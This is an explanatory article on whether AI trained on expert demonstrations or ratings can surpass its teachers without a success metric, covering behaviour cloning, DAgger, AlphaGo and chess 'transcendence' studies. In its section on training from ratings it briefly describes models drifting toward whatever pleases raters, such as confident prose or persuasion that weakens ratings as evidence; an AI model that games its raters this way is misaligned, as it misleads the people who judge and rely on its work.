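# Training AI on expert human performance when success cannot be measured

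## What it means to learn from experts, and what a success metric adds

AI models learn many of their skills from people who already have them. A developer may collect the games of strong Go players, the diagnoses of senior doctors or the code of professional programmers, and train a model to produce similar work. Or the developer may show the model's own attempts to such people and train it towards the ones they approve of. Either way, somebody has to decide who the experts are. For some tasks, they can be identified by a *success metric*, a measure of how well someone did the task that does not depend on an expert's opinion, such as whether they won a game or their forecast came true.

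A success metric also lets a model keep improving after it matches people, which is how programs came to play Go and chess better than any human. Fiction and philosophy have no such metric, and people disagree about whether a model can become better at them than the best people, and whether anyone could tell if it had. A model is *better than its teachers* if it does the task better than every person whose work went into its training; some papers call this transcendence. It is *superhuman* if it does the task better than the best human experts, which is a stricter standard because those experts may not be among its teachers.

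### Copying what experts did

A *demonstration* is a record of an expert doing the task. For training, developers split it into pairs of a situation and the action the expert took, such as a board position and a move, or a patient's file and a prescription. *Imitation learning* means training a model to produce what the expert would have produced in the same situation. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the expert as one or more "proficient agents" whose behaviour the learner observes. This definition assumes the expert is proficient and allows for non-human experts. Much of the research uses a computer program or a larger model as the expert, because it can answer any number of questions.

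The simplest form of imitation learning is *behaviour cloning*. The developer adjusts the model so as to make this quantity as small as possible:

average of −log p(expert's action | situation)

or, in symbols, −(1/N) Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ), where N is the number of pairs, sᵢ a situation and aᵢ the action the expert took in it. Here p is the probability that the model gives to the expert's actual choice. The quantity is zero if the model was certain of that choice every time, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

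If a model gives the expert's action probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 in three situations, the loss terms are the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average is 1.07. If training raises the last probability from 0.1 to 0.5, the average falls to 0.54. Training therefore pushes the model hardest in situations where it gave the expert's action a low probability.

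The formula contains no term for whether the action was good. Suppose that 70 of 100 equally respected experts choose A in some situation and 30 choose B, and that A is in fact right. The average is lowest, at 0.61, for a model that gives A 70% and B 30%. A model that has learned that A is right and gives it 99% scores worse, at 1.39. A developer can still recover A by having the copy always take its most probable action, which is one way a copy can outperform the experts it learned from. This corrects *independent errors*, which differ from expert to expert and cancel when combined, but not *shared errors*, which most experts make alike.

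Language model training begins the same way. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-word prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning, in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word or piece of a word. The "experts" in this first stage are all the people who wrote the text, whether or not they were good at their subject.

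### Why small errors grow, and asking the expert again

When a model trained to copy an expert makes a small error, it can end up in a situation the expert's examples don't cover. For example, if the expert always drove in the centre of the lane, a model that drifts half a metre to the left has no example of how to drive from there. It is then more likely to err again and move even further from the situations it learned from. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that if a model picks the wrong action with probability ε in the expert's own situations, its total penalty over a task of T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, where the penalty for each step is at most 1.

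The bound grows with the square of T because a first mistake at step t can spoil all the T − t steps that remain, and adding up ε(T − t) over the whole task gives about εT²/2. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the T²ε bound is 10 for a task of 100 steps and 40 for a task of 200. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2. The problem matters for a long game or a week of office work, but it hardly arises for a single diagnosis or forecast, which is only one step.

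The remedy is to ask the expert about the situations the copy actually reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) called their version DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The developer first trains a copy on a record of the expert doing the task. The copy then does the task, and the expert says what the right action would have been in each situation it reaches. The developer adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new copy on everything, and repeats the process.

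Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game where the kart could fall off the track. A person supplied the steering. Models trained only on the person's own laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were much alike and included no examples of recovery. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after fifteen. In a Super Mario game, the model trained only on its teacher's play often got stuck against obstacles. The teacher, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so the model had never seen what to do when standing next to an obstacle.

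DAgger's guarantee replaces T²ε with uTε plus a constant. The error rate ε is now measured on the situations that came up during the rounds, and u is the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T when a single mistake ruins everything, which makes the bound quadratic again. This fits an earlier worst-case result, cited in *Learning When to Stop* (2026), that quadratic growth is unavoidable for some problems even if the learner can ask the expert questions.

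A recent robot experiment isolates the effect well. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot arm to push objects aside and free a target while the arm blocked the camera. The teacher was a program that could see everything. Two copies of the learner were each trained on 26,373 of the teacher's answers. The copy trained on answers about situations the teacher got into succeeded in 66.7% of simulated scenes, while the copy trained on answers about situations it got into itself succeeded in 87.8%. The best version reached 90.7%, compared with 96.7% for the teacher.

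### What later theory has changed

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the usual view of plain copying, held for more than a decade, was too pessimistic. On that view, the gap between expert and copy grows with the square of the task's length, and asking the expert fixes this. The earlier analysis counted wrong actions step by step, while the 2024 paper considers the chance that copy and expert disagree at least once in a run. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that chance is the same whichever of the two is acting, because their runs are identical until the first disagreement. Minimising the average of −log p keeps this chance small, and the gap then shrinks in proportion to R/n, where n is the number of demonstrations and R is the largest total reward a run can earn. The gap doesn't depend on the task's length unless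 longer tasks also carry more reward, in which case it grows linearly.

The result holds only if the model can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and uses one set of parameters for all steps, as modern networks do. If the expert's choices are partly random and every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the task's length, and asking the expert does not help. When the model meets both conditions, Foster and colleagues proved that no method of asking the expert improves on plain copying in every case.

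The condition most likely to fail in practice is exact representation. It fails when a small model copies a large one, or when a model sees less than the expert saw. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that in such cases errors do grow with length, and that this holds for every training objective that is a sum of per-step losses. Methods that avoid this exist in theory, but they take too much computation to be practical. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) found another benefit of being able to question the expert: the learner then only needs to represent how well things would turn out after each action if the expert carried on from there. That can be much simpler than representing the expert's exact choices, and no method that learns from a fixed set of demonstrations can rely on it in general. In their experiments, the advantage was largest when the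 learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

When actions are continuous, like a steering angle, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025). Errors grow at most polynomially with discrete actions, such as words or game moves.

All this work measures the copy against the expert, and at best it guarantees that the copy will do equally well. Foster and colleagues note that their expert can be any policy, even a poor one. Solving compounding error brings a copy up to the expert's level. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that, across the field, imitation models are generally not meant to outperform the expert, although some methods add ways to correct the expert's mistakes.

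### Training towards what experts approve of

The second way to learn from experts is to have them rate the model's own work. An *expert rating* is an expert's score or ranking of work done by someone else, human or model. For example, the model writes two summaries of a legal case, and a lawyer marks the second as better. *Reinforcement learning* then makes summaries like the second more likely. In this method, a model tries things and training changes it to do more of what scored well. Developers often train another model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings, or have experts write their criteria as a checklist, called a rubric.

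Experts need less skill to give ratings than to give demonstrations. A reader who could not write a good novel may still know which of two is better, and a rater may recognise a solution they would never have thought of. So ratings could in principle train a model to outperform its raters. As in DAgger, the expert also responds to what the model actually does, including its mistakes.

The weakness of training on ratings is that it reinforces whatever raises the score. If raters favor confident prose, the model becomes more confident, whether or not it is right more often. A model that only copies an honest expert is not under this pressure, because the expert was not trying to impress a rater. Ratings also become weaker evidence of quality as a model gets better at persuading. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike described the difficulty of testing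 whether an AI assistant helps raters. The test requires real tasks that are too hard for people to judge unaided but have a known answer, and such tasks are hard to find.

### What the metric does

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) used a success metric in three ways when training models on software tasks. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, they taught two small language models to fix faults in real code, with a larger model as the teacher. The metric was whether the repaired program passed its tests. For plain copying, they used the tests to discard the teacher's failed attempts, so the small models learned only from successful demonstrations. For reinforcement learning, passing the tests was the reward. Finally, they measured each trained model by the share of problems it solved.

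They also set out the training methods in one scheme, part of which looks like this:

| Method | Situations in the training data | Source of the actions | Weight given to each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Those the teacher reached | The teacher | All equal |
| DAgger | A mixture, moving towards those the learner reached | The teacher | All equal |
| Reinforcement learning | Those the learner reached | The learner | How much better than usual it scored |

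The last row is the only one in which the model can learn from an action that the teacher would not have taken. In that row, the teacher's opinion still affects training if the score comes from expert ratings, but not if it comes from tests.

Learning from a teacher can still work better than learning from a metric at some stages, because a teacher can comment on every step of a long attempt, while passing or failing provides only one bit of information. In Li and colleagues' experiment, DAgger did best, solving 27.3% of the problems in a standard test set with the smaller model and 29.8% with the larger, and beat reinforcement learning at both sizes. A learner well below its teacher has much to gain from copying, but once it reaches the teacher's level, it needs a metric to improve further.

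A success metric is also needed to find out whether a model has surpassed the experts. An *expert label* is an expert's judgement used as the right answer in training or testing, and an *outcome label* is what later happened, used in the same way. Suppose that experts answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and a model does so 95% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. Scored against outcome labels, the model beats the experts by five points. Scored against expert labels, every answer that the model gets right and the experts get wrong counts as an error. The model then scores only 86%, while a perfect copy of the experts would score 100%.

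A metric has to measure the right thing. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a robot that can make all the correct motions for washing a cup and still leave it dirty, so cleanliness has to be checked separately. Code can likewise pass its tests and still be poor.

### Slow checks, costly checks and missing ones

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily the results can be checked. Wei lists five properties that make checking easy: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked by quality. The first property concerns whether there is a standard to check against, while the other four concern how efficiently and precisely the check can be done.

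People often use "hard to verify" or "fuzzy" to describe tasks that lack a ready success metric for quite different reasons. For some tasks, the answer comes late. A forecast about the next election can be scored exactly, but only after the election, and a business plan becomes easier to judge once there has been time to test its predictions. Other tasks have an expensive check, such as a clinical trial. In both cases, a success metric is available with enough time and money, and AI that shortens the wait or lowers the price would make it easier to get.

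Other checks are too dangerous to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, calls tasks that would require such checks "unsafe to verify". For example, one could test whether a powerful AI system can be trusted by giving it the means to do great harm. The outcome would be informative, but it cannot serve as routine feedback.

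The remaining tasks have no accepted check, not even an expensive one. *Benchmarking real work* separates tasks with an unclear goal, such as writing a good novel, from tasks with a clear goal whose achievement is hard to establish. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, sorts whole fields by how people evaluate work in them. Some fields have a number that people try to increase. Some are like normal science, where Carlsmith thinks humanity has a good record of judging results. Others are conceptual, and people can do little to evaluate work in them except think it over. Philosophy is the clearest example, and most of its old disputes remain unsettled after centuries.

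The lack of a success metric would matter less if expert judgement were sound. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines fuzzy tasks as those "without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Experts share systematic flaws, so adding more experts does not remove them. Without a metric, it is also hard to establish whether judgement in a given field is flawed in this way.

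### The argument for a ceiling at expert level

Put together, these points give an argument that learning from experts, without a success metric, stops at about the level of the experts.

1. Training on experts rewards likeness to them: doing what they did, in the case of demonstrations, or producing what they approve of, in the case of ratings.
2. To go beyond the experts a model has to depart from them, and most departures are for the worse. It therefore needs a signal that tells a better answer from one that is merely different.
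3. Where there is no success metric, only the experts supply such a signal.
4. Nothing independent of expert judgement shows who the experts are, or whether they are right where they agree.
5. So a model trained in this way stops at about expert level, and if one did go further, nobody could show that it had.

This claim still has to be tested, and cases from Go to philosophy bear on different parts of it. The training formula rewards likeness to the experts, but the resulting model may still do better than the people it copied, as the example of the 70 and 30 experts suggests. How much better it can do depends on how many of the experts' errors are independent. A model that does better than the experts it learned from is not necessarily superhuman.

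The third premise seems the most open to dispute. If judging is much easier than doing, experts can supply a useful signal well above their own level of performance, up to the best work they can recognise. For example, a good argument can convince a philosopher who would never have found it. But bad arguments can also convince philosophers, and the premise holds to the extent that experts cannot tell the two apart. There may also be partial substitutes for a metric, such as a person's record on related tasks that do have one, which would weaken the fourth premise as well.

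The conclusion makes two claims, and one could be true without the other. A model might surpass the experts without anyone being able to prove it. If experts judging blind preferred the model's work to that of the best people in the field, this would be evidence against a ceiling at expert level, but only for someone who already trusted those experts to judge work that is better than their own.

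## Go: copying expert games, then learning from wins

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more territory than the other, and a player who completely encloses a group of the opponent's stones removes it from the board. A typical position offers about 250 choices and a typical game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. Until 2015, the best programs played like strong amateurs.

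The success metric in Go is whether a player won. The same metric can be used to identify experts, because Go servers rank players by their results. Amateurs rise through the kyu grades and then from 1 dan to 9 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale.

### A good predictor and a mediocre player

In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), Maddison, Huang and colleagues tested how well a program could play by copying alone. They trained a neural network to predict the next move in games from the KGS Go Server, and it was right for 55% of positions in games it hadn't seen. Huang, a 6-dan player, got 52% on the same task. But when the network always played the move it rated most probable, it won only 11% of games against Pachi, a program ranked 2 dan on KGS.

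The researchers included each player's rank in the training data so that they could have the network imitate players of a particular rank. Against a fixed opponent, the network won 49% of games when imitating 1-dan players and 68% when imitating 9-dan players.

AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, started from the same idea. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes training a network to predict the move played in each of 29.4 million positions from 160,000 KGS games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan. The most accurate version predicted 57.0% of expert moves in positions kept back for testing, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system from another group. In matches, AlphaGo used a faster version that predicted 55.4%.

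The copying network, playing alone and without looking ahead, had an Elo rating of 1,517. A lead of 230 Elo points means winning about 79% of games. The program Pachi was rated 1,298, and two commercial programs ranked 6 dan on KGS were rated about 1,900. The network therefore seems to have been weaker than all the experts it copied, although program ratings correspond only roughly to human ranks.

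A likely reason is that strong players read many moves ahead before they choose, while the network had to pick a move from the current position without reading ahead. Prediction accuracy also counts all disagreements equally. In a game with about 75 moves per player, a network that matches the expert 57% of the time differs on about 32 moves. Many of those differences are harmless, because several moves can be equally good, but one of them may lose the game.

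### How a win becomes a training signal

The team next improved the copy through *self-play*, in which a program learns from games against itself. It worked as follows:

1. The current network plays a whole game against a randomly chosen earlier version of itself. It picks each move at random according to its own probabilities, so it sometimes tries moves it considers unlikely.
2. The rules determine the winner. The result, z, is +1 if the current network won and −1 if it lost. No move receives a score before the game ends.
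3. Training goes back through the game and, for every move a that the network made in a situation s, changes the network's parameters in the direction z × (gradient of log p(a | s)). After a win, this makes all its moves in that game more likely. After a loss, it makes them all less likely.
4. The new network plays more games, and from time to time it joins the pool of opponents.

This is the log p(a | s) term from behaviour cloning, applied to the network's own moves and multiplied by the result of the game.

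This signal is crude, because a lost game can contain excellent moves and training discourages those too. It works because there are so many games. Suppose the network tries a certain move in 1,000 games and wins 550 of them. Training makes the move more likely 550 times and less likely 450 times, a net of 100 increases. A move that wins only 480 of 1,000 games gets a net of 40 decreases. Training can therefore favor the first move without anyone knowing why it is better.

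AlphaGo's network played 1.28 million such games in one day. It then won more than 80% of games against the copy it had started from and 85% against Pachi, still without looking ahead.

Self-play also supplied enough games to train a second network, which estimated who would win from a given position. When the team trained this network on the human games, it memorised the results, and its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. All the positions in a game share one result, so the 160,000 human games contained only 160,000 results. The team then generated 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play. After training on these, the network's errors were almost equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

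In matches, AlphaGo combined its networks with a tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move. One network suggested moves to explore, and a second network, together with quick simulated games, judged the resulting positions. The network that copied human players was better at suggesting moves than the self-play network, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while training on wins concentrates on a single best one. A network trained on the self-play network's games judged positions better than one based on the network that copied human players.

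In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5 games to 0, becoming the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. In March 2016, a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4 games to 1.

### AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It started with only the rules and played random moves at first. A single network produced both move probabilities, p, and an estimate of who would win, v.

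In each position, AlphaGo Zero ran a search of 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the network. The search produced a new set of move probabilities, π, which was usually much better than the network's first guess. AlphaGo Zero chose its move from π, and the game continued to the end, which gave the result z. Training then made this quantity as small as possible:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a small penalty on large parameters

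The first term trains the network to predict the winner. The second is behaviour cloning again, but the network now copies the program's own search instead of a human expert. Once the network has learned to make the search's choices without searching, the next search starts from better guesses and finds even better moves. The blog essay *AlphaGo Zero* (Modern Descartes, 2017) describes the general recipe as combining a way to turn computing time into better assessments with a way to learn from them.

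Actual game results keep this process from drifting. Without them, a search that relied on wrong estimates could go on confirming them. Game results were also used to choose which network generated the training games. A new network took over only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one.

AlphaGo Zero needed 36 hours of training to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, reached the highest rating in the table.

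| Program | Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's copying network, without search | Human games | 1,517 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | Self-play only | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Self-play only | 5,185 |

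Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in the DeepMind blog post *AlphaGo Zero* that the new method was stronger because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The 100 to 0 match is weak evidence for this, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. When the researchers trained old and new designs on the same data, two design changes added about 600 Elo points each. AlphaGo Master is also a counterexample to the idea that starting from human games permanently limits a program. It began with human games, used the new design and learning method, and ended up more than 1,100 points above the version that beat Lee Sedol. In January 2017, it won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals. AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, but Master also used hand-written features that AlphaGo Zero did not.

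### The same network with two kinds of training

Silver and colleagues ran a better test of copying by comparing two networks of the same design. They trained one on the human games from KGS and the other by self-play, and both used search when they played. The network trained on human games was stronger at first, but the self-play network overtook it within 24 hours of training and ended up much stronger.

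The copy remained better at predicting human moves. It predicted 54.3% of the moves in a separate collection of professional games, while the self-play network predicted 49.0% after three days. The self-play network was better at predicting who won those games, with an average squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. One sentence in the paper reverses this result, but the table of results is clear. The comparison on winners is less even than the one on moves, because the researchers gave the copy's training on results a very low weight to stop it memorising them.

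Predicting expert moves and playing well are different goals. While a program is weak, improving at one tends to mean improving at the other. In the 2014 experiments, networks that predicted more expert moves also won more games. The goals diverge once a program can find moves that experts would not have played, because scoring it against expert moves would count each of those as a mistake. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations they had not known.

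The comparison is limited as a test of human teaching because the copy learned from amateur games. A copy trained on the best professionals' games might have done better, though it would still have learned the errors those professionals share.

### The lesson Silver and Sutton draw

In the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, generalise from such results. They argue that AI has been in an "era of human data", in which models learn from what people have written and what they approve of. They think this approach can reproduce many human abilities but probably cannot produce superhuman ones in many important fields. In the coming "era of experience", they expect AI systems to learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions.

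Silver and Sutton's main distinction is between two sources of reward. In "human prejudgement", an expert decides whether an action is good before seeing its consequences. They say this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the system cannot discover strategies that the expert undervalues. A "grounded" reward comes from the action's consequences, though a person can still provide it. For example, someone who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty gives a grounded reward, while an expert who judges the recipe does not.

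Silver and Sutton support this with a thought experiment. A system trained on the thoughts and answers of experts from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on experts from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world. Without such tests, they write, a system becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

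The essay sometimes claims more than the evidence from Go supports. For example, it says that systems trained on human data and ratings "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". AlphaGo's copying network was weaker than the experts it copied, but some chess models have surpassed the players they copied through copying alone. Silver also has a commercial interest in the essay's thesis. He founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn beyond the limits of human-generated data, according to Sovereign AI (2026), an investor in the company.

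Silver and Sutton acknowledge that programs like AlphaGo handled closed problems with one exact reward, but did not progress to open-ended problems with many, seemingly ill-defined rewards. They expect to draw rewards for open-ended problems from quantities that the world already provides, such as exam results, heart rates, costs and sales. A user would state a goal, and the system would choose and combine quantities that fit it, then correct its choice over time based on how satisfied the user was.

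This could work well for fitness or language learning, where users can eventually tell whether they got what they wanted, but it is less convincing where they can't. An exam mark is exact, but people can disagree about how well it measures someone's Spanish, so somebody has to judge whether it is the right thing to maximise.

### What Go has that most tasks lack

Go has exact rules, and AlphaGo Zero's search depends on them to know which position will follow each move. Silver and colleagues list perfect knowledge of the rules first among the things the program was given. A doctor has no such rules for predicting how a patient will be a month after starting a drug. A program could learn to predict this, but a search based on faulty predictions may favour treatments that only look good because of the faults.

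A Go program can also practice without harming anyone, whereas no hospital could let a program learn from 4.9 million treatments that began with random choices. Self-play always provides an opponent of about the right strength, and it has become much cheaper. In *Eric Jang*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, says that a few thousand dollars of rented computing can now do what once took a research team and millions of dollars.

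Finally, nobody can dispute the result of a Go game, although programs needed formal rules to make this true. Jang explains that human players usually stop before everything on the board is settled, and then agree on which stones are lost. If they disagree, they play on. A computer can't rely on such an agreement, so Go programs train under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give every final position a definite score. These rules can award points for stones that any experienced player would consider lost, so programs have to keep playing until the stones are captured. This replaces the players' judgement without changing what it means to win, because players could already settle a disagreement by playing on, whereas critics who disagree about a novel have no equivalent way to settle it.

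## Chess: why a copy of many players can beat each of them

The network that copied Go players was weaker than they were. In chess, some copies play better than every person they learned from, although their training included no self-play and no reward for winning. They can do this because a large group of weak players makes many different mistakes, and a copy of the whole group can avoid most of those mistakes.

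Chess ratings make the comparison possible. They work like the Elo ratings in Go, so a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, counting a draw as half a win. Lichess, a free chess website, uses a rating system of this kind and publishes its users' games.

### Copies of players rated below 1000

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, started with about a billion Lichess games and trained three models only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each model had 50 million parameters, which is small for a language model, and learned to predict the next character in games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The text did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. It did include each game's result, but training gave no extra weight to the winner's moves.

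To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, at three of its skill levels. They had already matched these levels to Lichess ratings of about 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model that failed to write a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

They repeated the test at different *temperatures*, a setting that controls how a model picks from its own probabilities. At temperature 1, a model that gives a move a 40% probability plays it 40% of the time. Lower temperatures favour the most likely moves more strongly. The usual method raises every probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If one move has 40% and three others have 20% each, a temperature of 0.5 gives the first move 57%, and a temperature of 0.1 gives it 99.7%.

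At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most likely move, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. Elsewhere the paper reports a rating nearer 1450 for the model capped at 1000, which is still a large gain, since a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93%. Both models surpassed their teachers only at low temperatures, and the model capped at 1500 did not surpass its teachers at all.

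Zhang and colleagues also looked at where the gain came from. They took 100 games by the model capped at 1000 and, for each move it had played, drew 100 moves it might have played at temperature 1. Stockfish then estimated the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised this chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to just under 40%. The gain was small in most positions and exceeded five points in some. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing reasonably for a while and then making one serious blunder.

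### Why sampling cannot beat the best player

Zhang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a copy can't beat the best of its teachers if it samples moves at temperature 1. The proof is short:

1. Suppose there are k players, and player i chooses move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y | x). All of them contribute equally to the training data for every position.
2. A perfectly trained copy then gives each move the average of the players' probabilities, (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x).
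3. A player's expected reward is the sum, over all moves, of the probability of the move times how good it is. This is linear in the probabilities, so the copy's expected reward is the average of the players' expected rewards.
4. An average can't be higher than its highest term. If three players score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the copy scores 0.6.

The third step fails if the copy always chooses the most likely move. A move's chance of being chosen then jumps from 0 to 100% once it overtakes the others, instead of rising in proportion to its probability. In effect, the players vote on each move and the copy plays the winning move. Zhang and colleagues proved that if this vote beats the best player, then sampling at any low enough temperature does too.

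Whether the vote beats the best player depends on how the players' mistakes are spread across moves. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the rest split evenly over three others. A randomly chosen player is right 40% of the time, and so is a copy that samples from the players' moves. A copy that always plays the most likely move is right every time in this position, because each wrong move gets only 20%. The errors are outvoted, as independent errors would be.

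In another position, 30% of players find the best move, 45% make the same blunder and 25% play something else. The copy that plays its most likely move blunders every time here, so it does worse than a typical player. Voting fails in this position because the players' most common move is a shared error.

A full game contains both kinds of position. If q is the fraction of positions of the first kind, the vote is right in a fraction q of all positions, while a player is right in 0.4q + 0.3(1 − q). The vote does better than the player when q is more than one third. But the game records alone don't show which kind a position is. To someone who only knows how often people played each move, the blunder played 45% of the time looks like a safer choice than the best move played 40% of the time.

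Zhang and colleagues describe two cases in which the vote is certain to help. In the first, a single expert usually plays the best move but sometimes picks a move at random. The best move is still the most likely, so a copy at low temperature removes the random errors and beats the expert. In the second, each expert is perfect in one type of position and plays at random elsewhere. With 10 such experts, 10 equally common types of position and 20 legal moves, the best move has a probability of 14.5% averaged across the experts, and every other move has 4.5%. The vote therefore always picks the best move, although each expert plays it only 14.5% of the time overall.

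### How well voting works in real games

The idea behind these results appears in Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century. If a group votes between two options, and each member judges independently and is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extended the theorem to any number of options. Each voter then needs only to be more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one, even if the chance of being right is well below half.

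Group size matters when the margin is small. List and Goodin considered voters who each have a 40% chance of choosing the correct option and 30%, 20% and 10% chances of choosing three others. The correct option gets more votes than any other 51% of the time with 11 voters, 77% with 51 and 98% with 301. *Jury theorems*, an overview, explains that such results usually assume independence and competence. The position with the popular blunder violates the competence assumption, so adding more such players only makes the wrong result more certain.

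After about 15 moves, almost every chess game reaches a position that nobody else in the data has faced, so there is usually no actual group of players whose moves can be counted as votes. The copy has to estimate, from similar positions, what a crowd of such players would have done. Zhang and colleagues found signs that their model could do this, because it represented similar positions in similar ways and had learned to detect which side was winning.

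The paper attributes the failure of the model capped at 1500 to a lack of diversity in its data. In positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, players' moves varied most in the data capped at 1000, less at 1300 and least at 1500. The paper interprets this to mean that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes.

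This explanation is plausible but not well tested. The three sets of games differ in strength as well as variety, and the measure of variety covers mainly openings and endgames, where positions recur. Players can also vary because several moves are equally good, and the vote then has no errors to correct. Another possible explanation is that a small model playing without a board can't play far above a 1500 rating, whatever games it learns from. Zhang and colleagues varied diversity directly in an artificial task, in which five simulated experts sorted data into ten classes. The copy beat its experts when they differed widely and the temperature was low.

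A separate project had already found a similar effect. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues presented nine networks in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, each trained to predict the moves of Lichess players at one level between 1100 and 1900. All nine play above the level they learned from. The team compares playing the weakest version to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players", whose individual mistakes tend to average out. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that this version has a Lichess rating of 1487 in fast games.

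The Maia project also shows that players share many errors. When someone makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time. In one position, the networks predict that players keep choosing a tempting but wrong pawn move until they reach a rating of about 1500. Weaker players would also choose that move if they voted.

Strong players also blunder more often than weak ones in some positions. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the result of perfect play. They could therefore define a blunder exactly, as a move that turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss. They defined the danger of a position as the share of legal moves that are blunders. Raising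 this share by 0.2 increased the error rate more than an extra 600 rating points reduced it. In a few common positions where the player to move had a forced win, higher-rated players blundered more often than lower-rated ones.

Players tend to make errors in the same positions, which is one way errors can fail to be independent. The vote still picks a correct move if those errors are spread over many different moves. It fails only when one wrong move is more popular than every correct one.

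These findings may also help explain why the Go copy did worse. It learned from strong amateurs, who probably made fewer random mistakes that a vote could remove.

### Learning from specialists

The proof about sampling assumes that every expert contributes equally to every question. Ordinary writing is different, because lawyers write more about law and doctors more about medicine. This gives a copy another way to do better than any one of its teachers. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three routes:

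- **Skill denoising:** the experts all answer the same questions, and their independent errors cancel out.
- **Skill selection:** different experts know different subjects, and the model answers each question like those who know that subject.
- **Skill generalisation:** no single expert can answer the question, but the model combines what several of them know.

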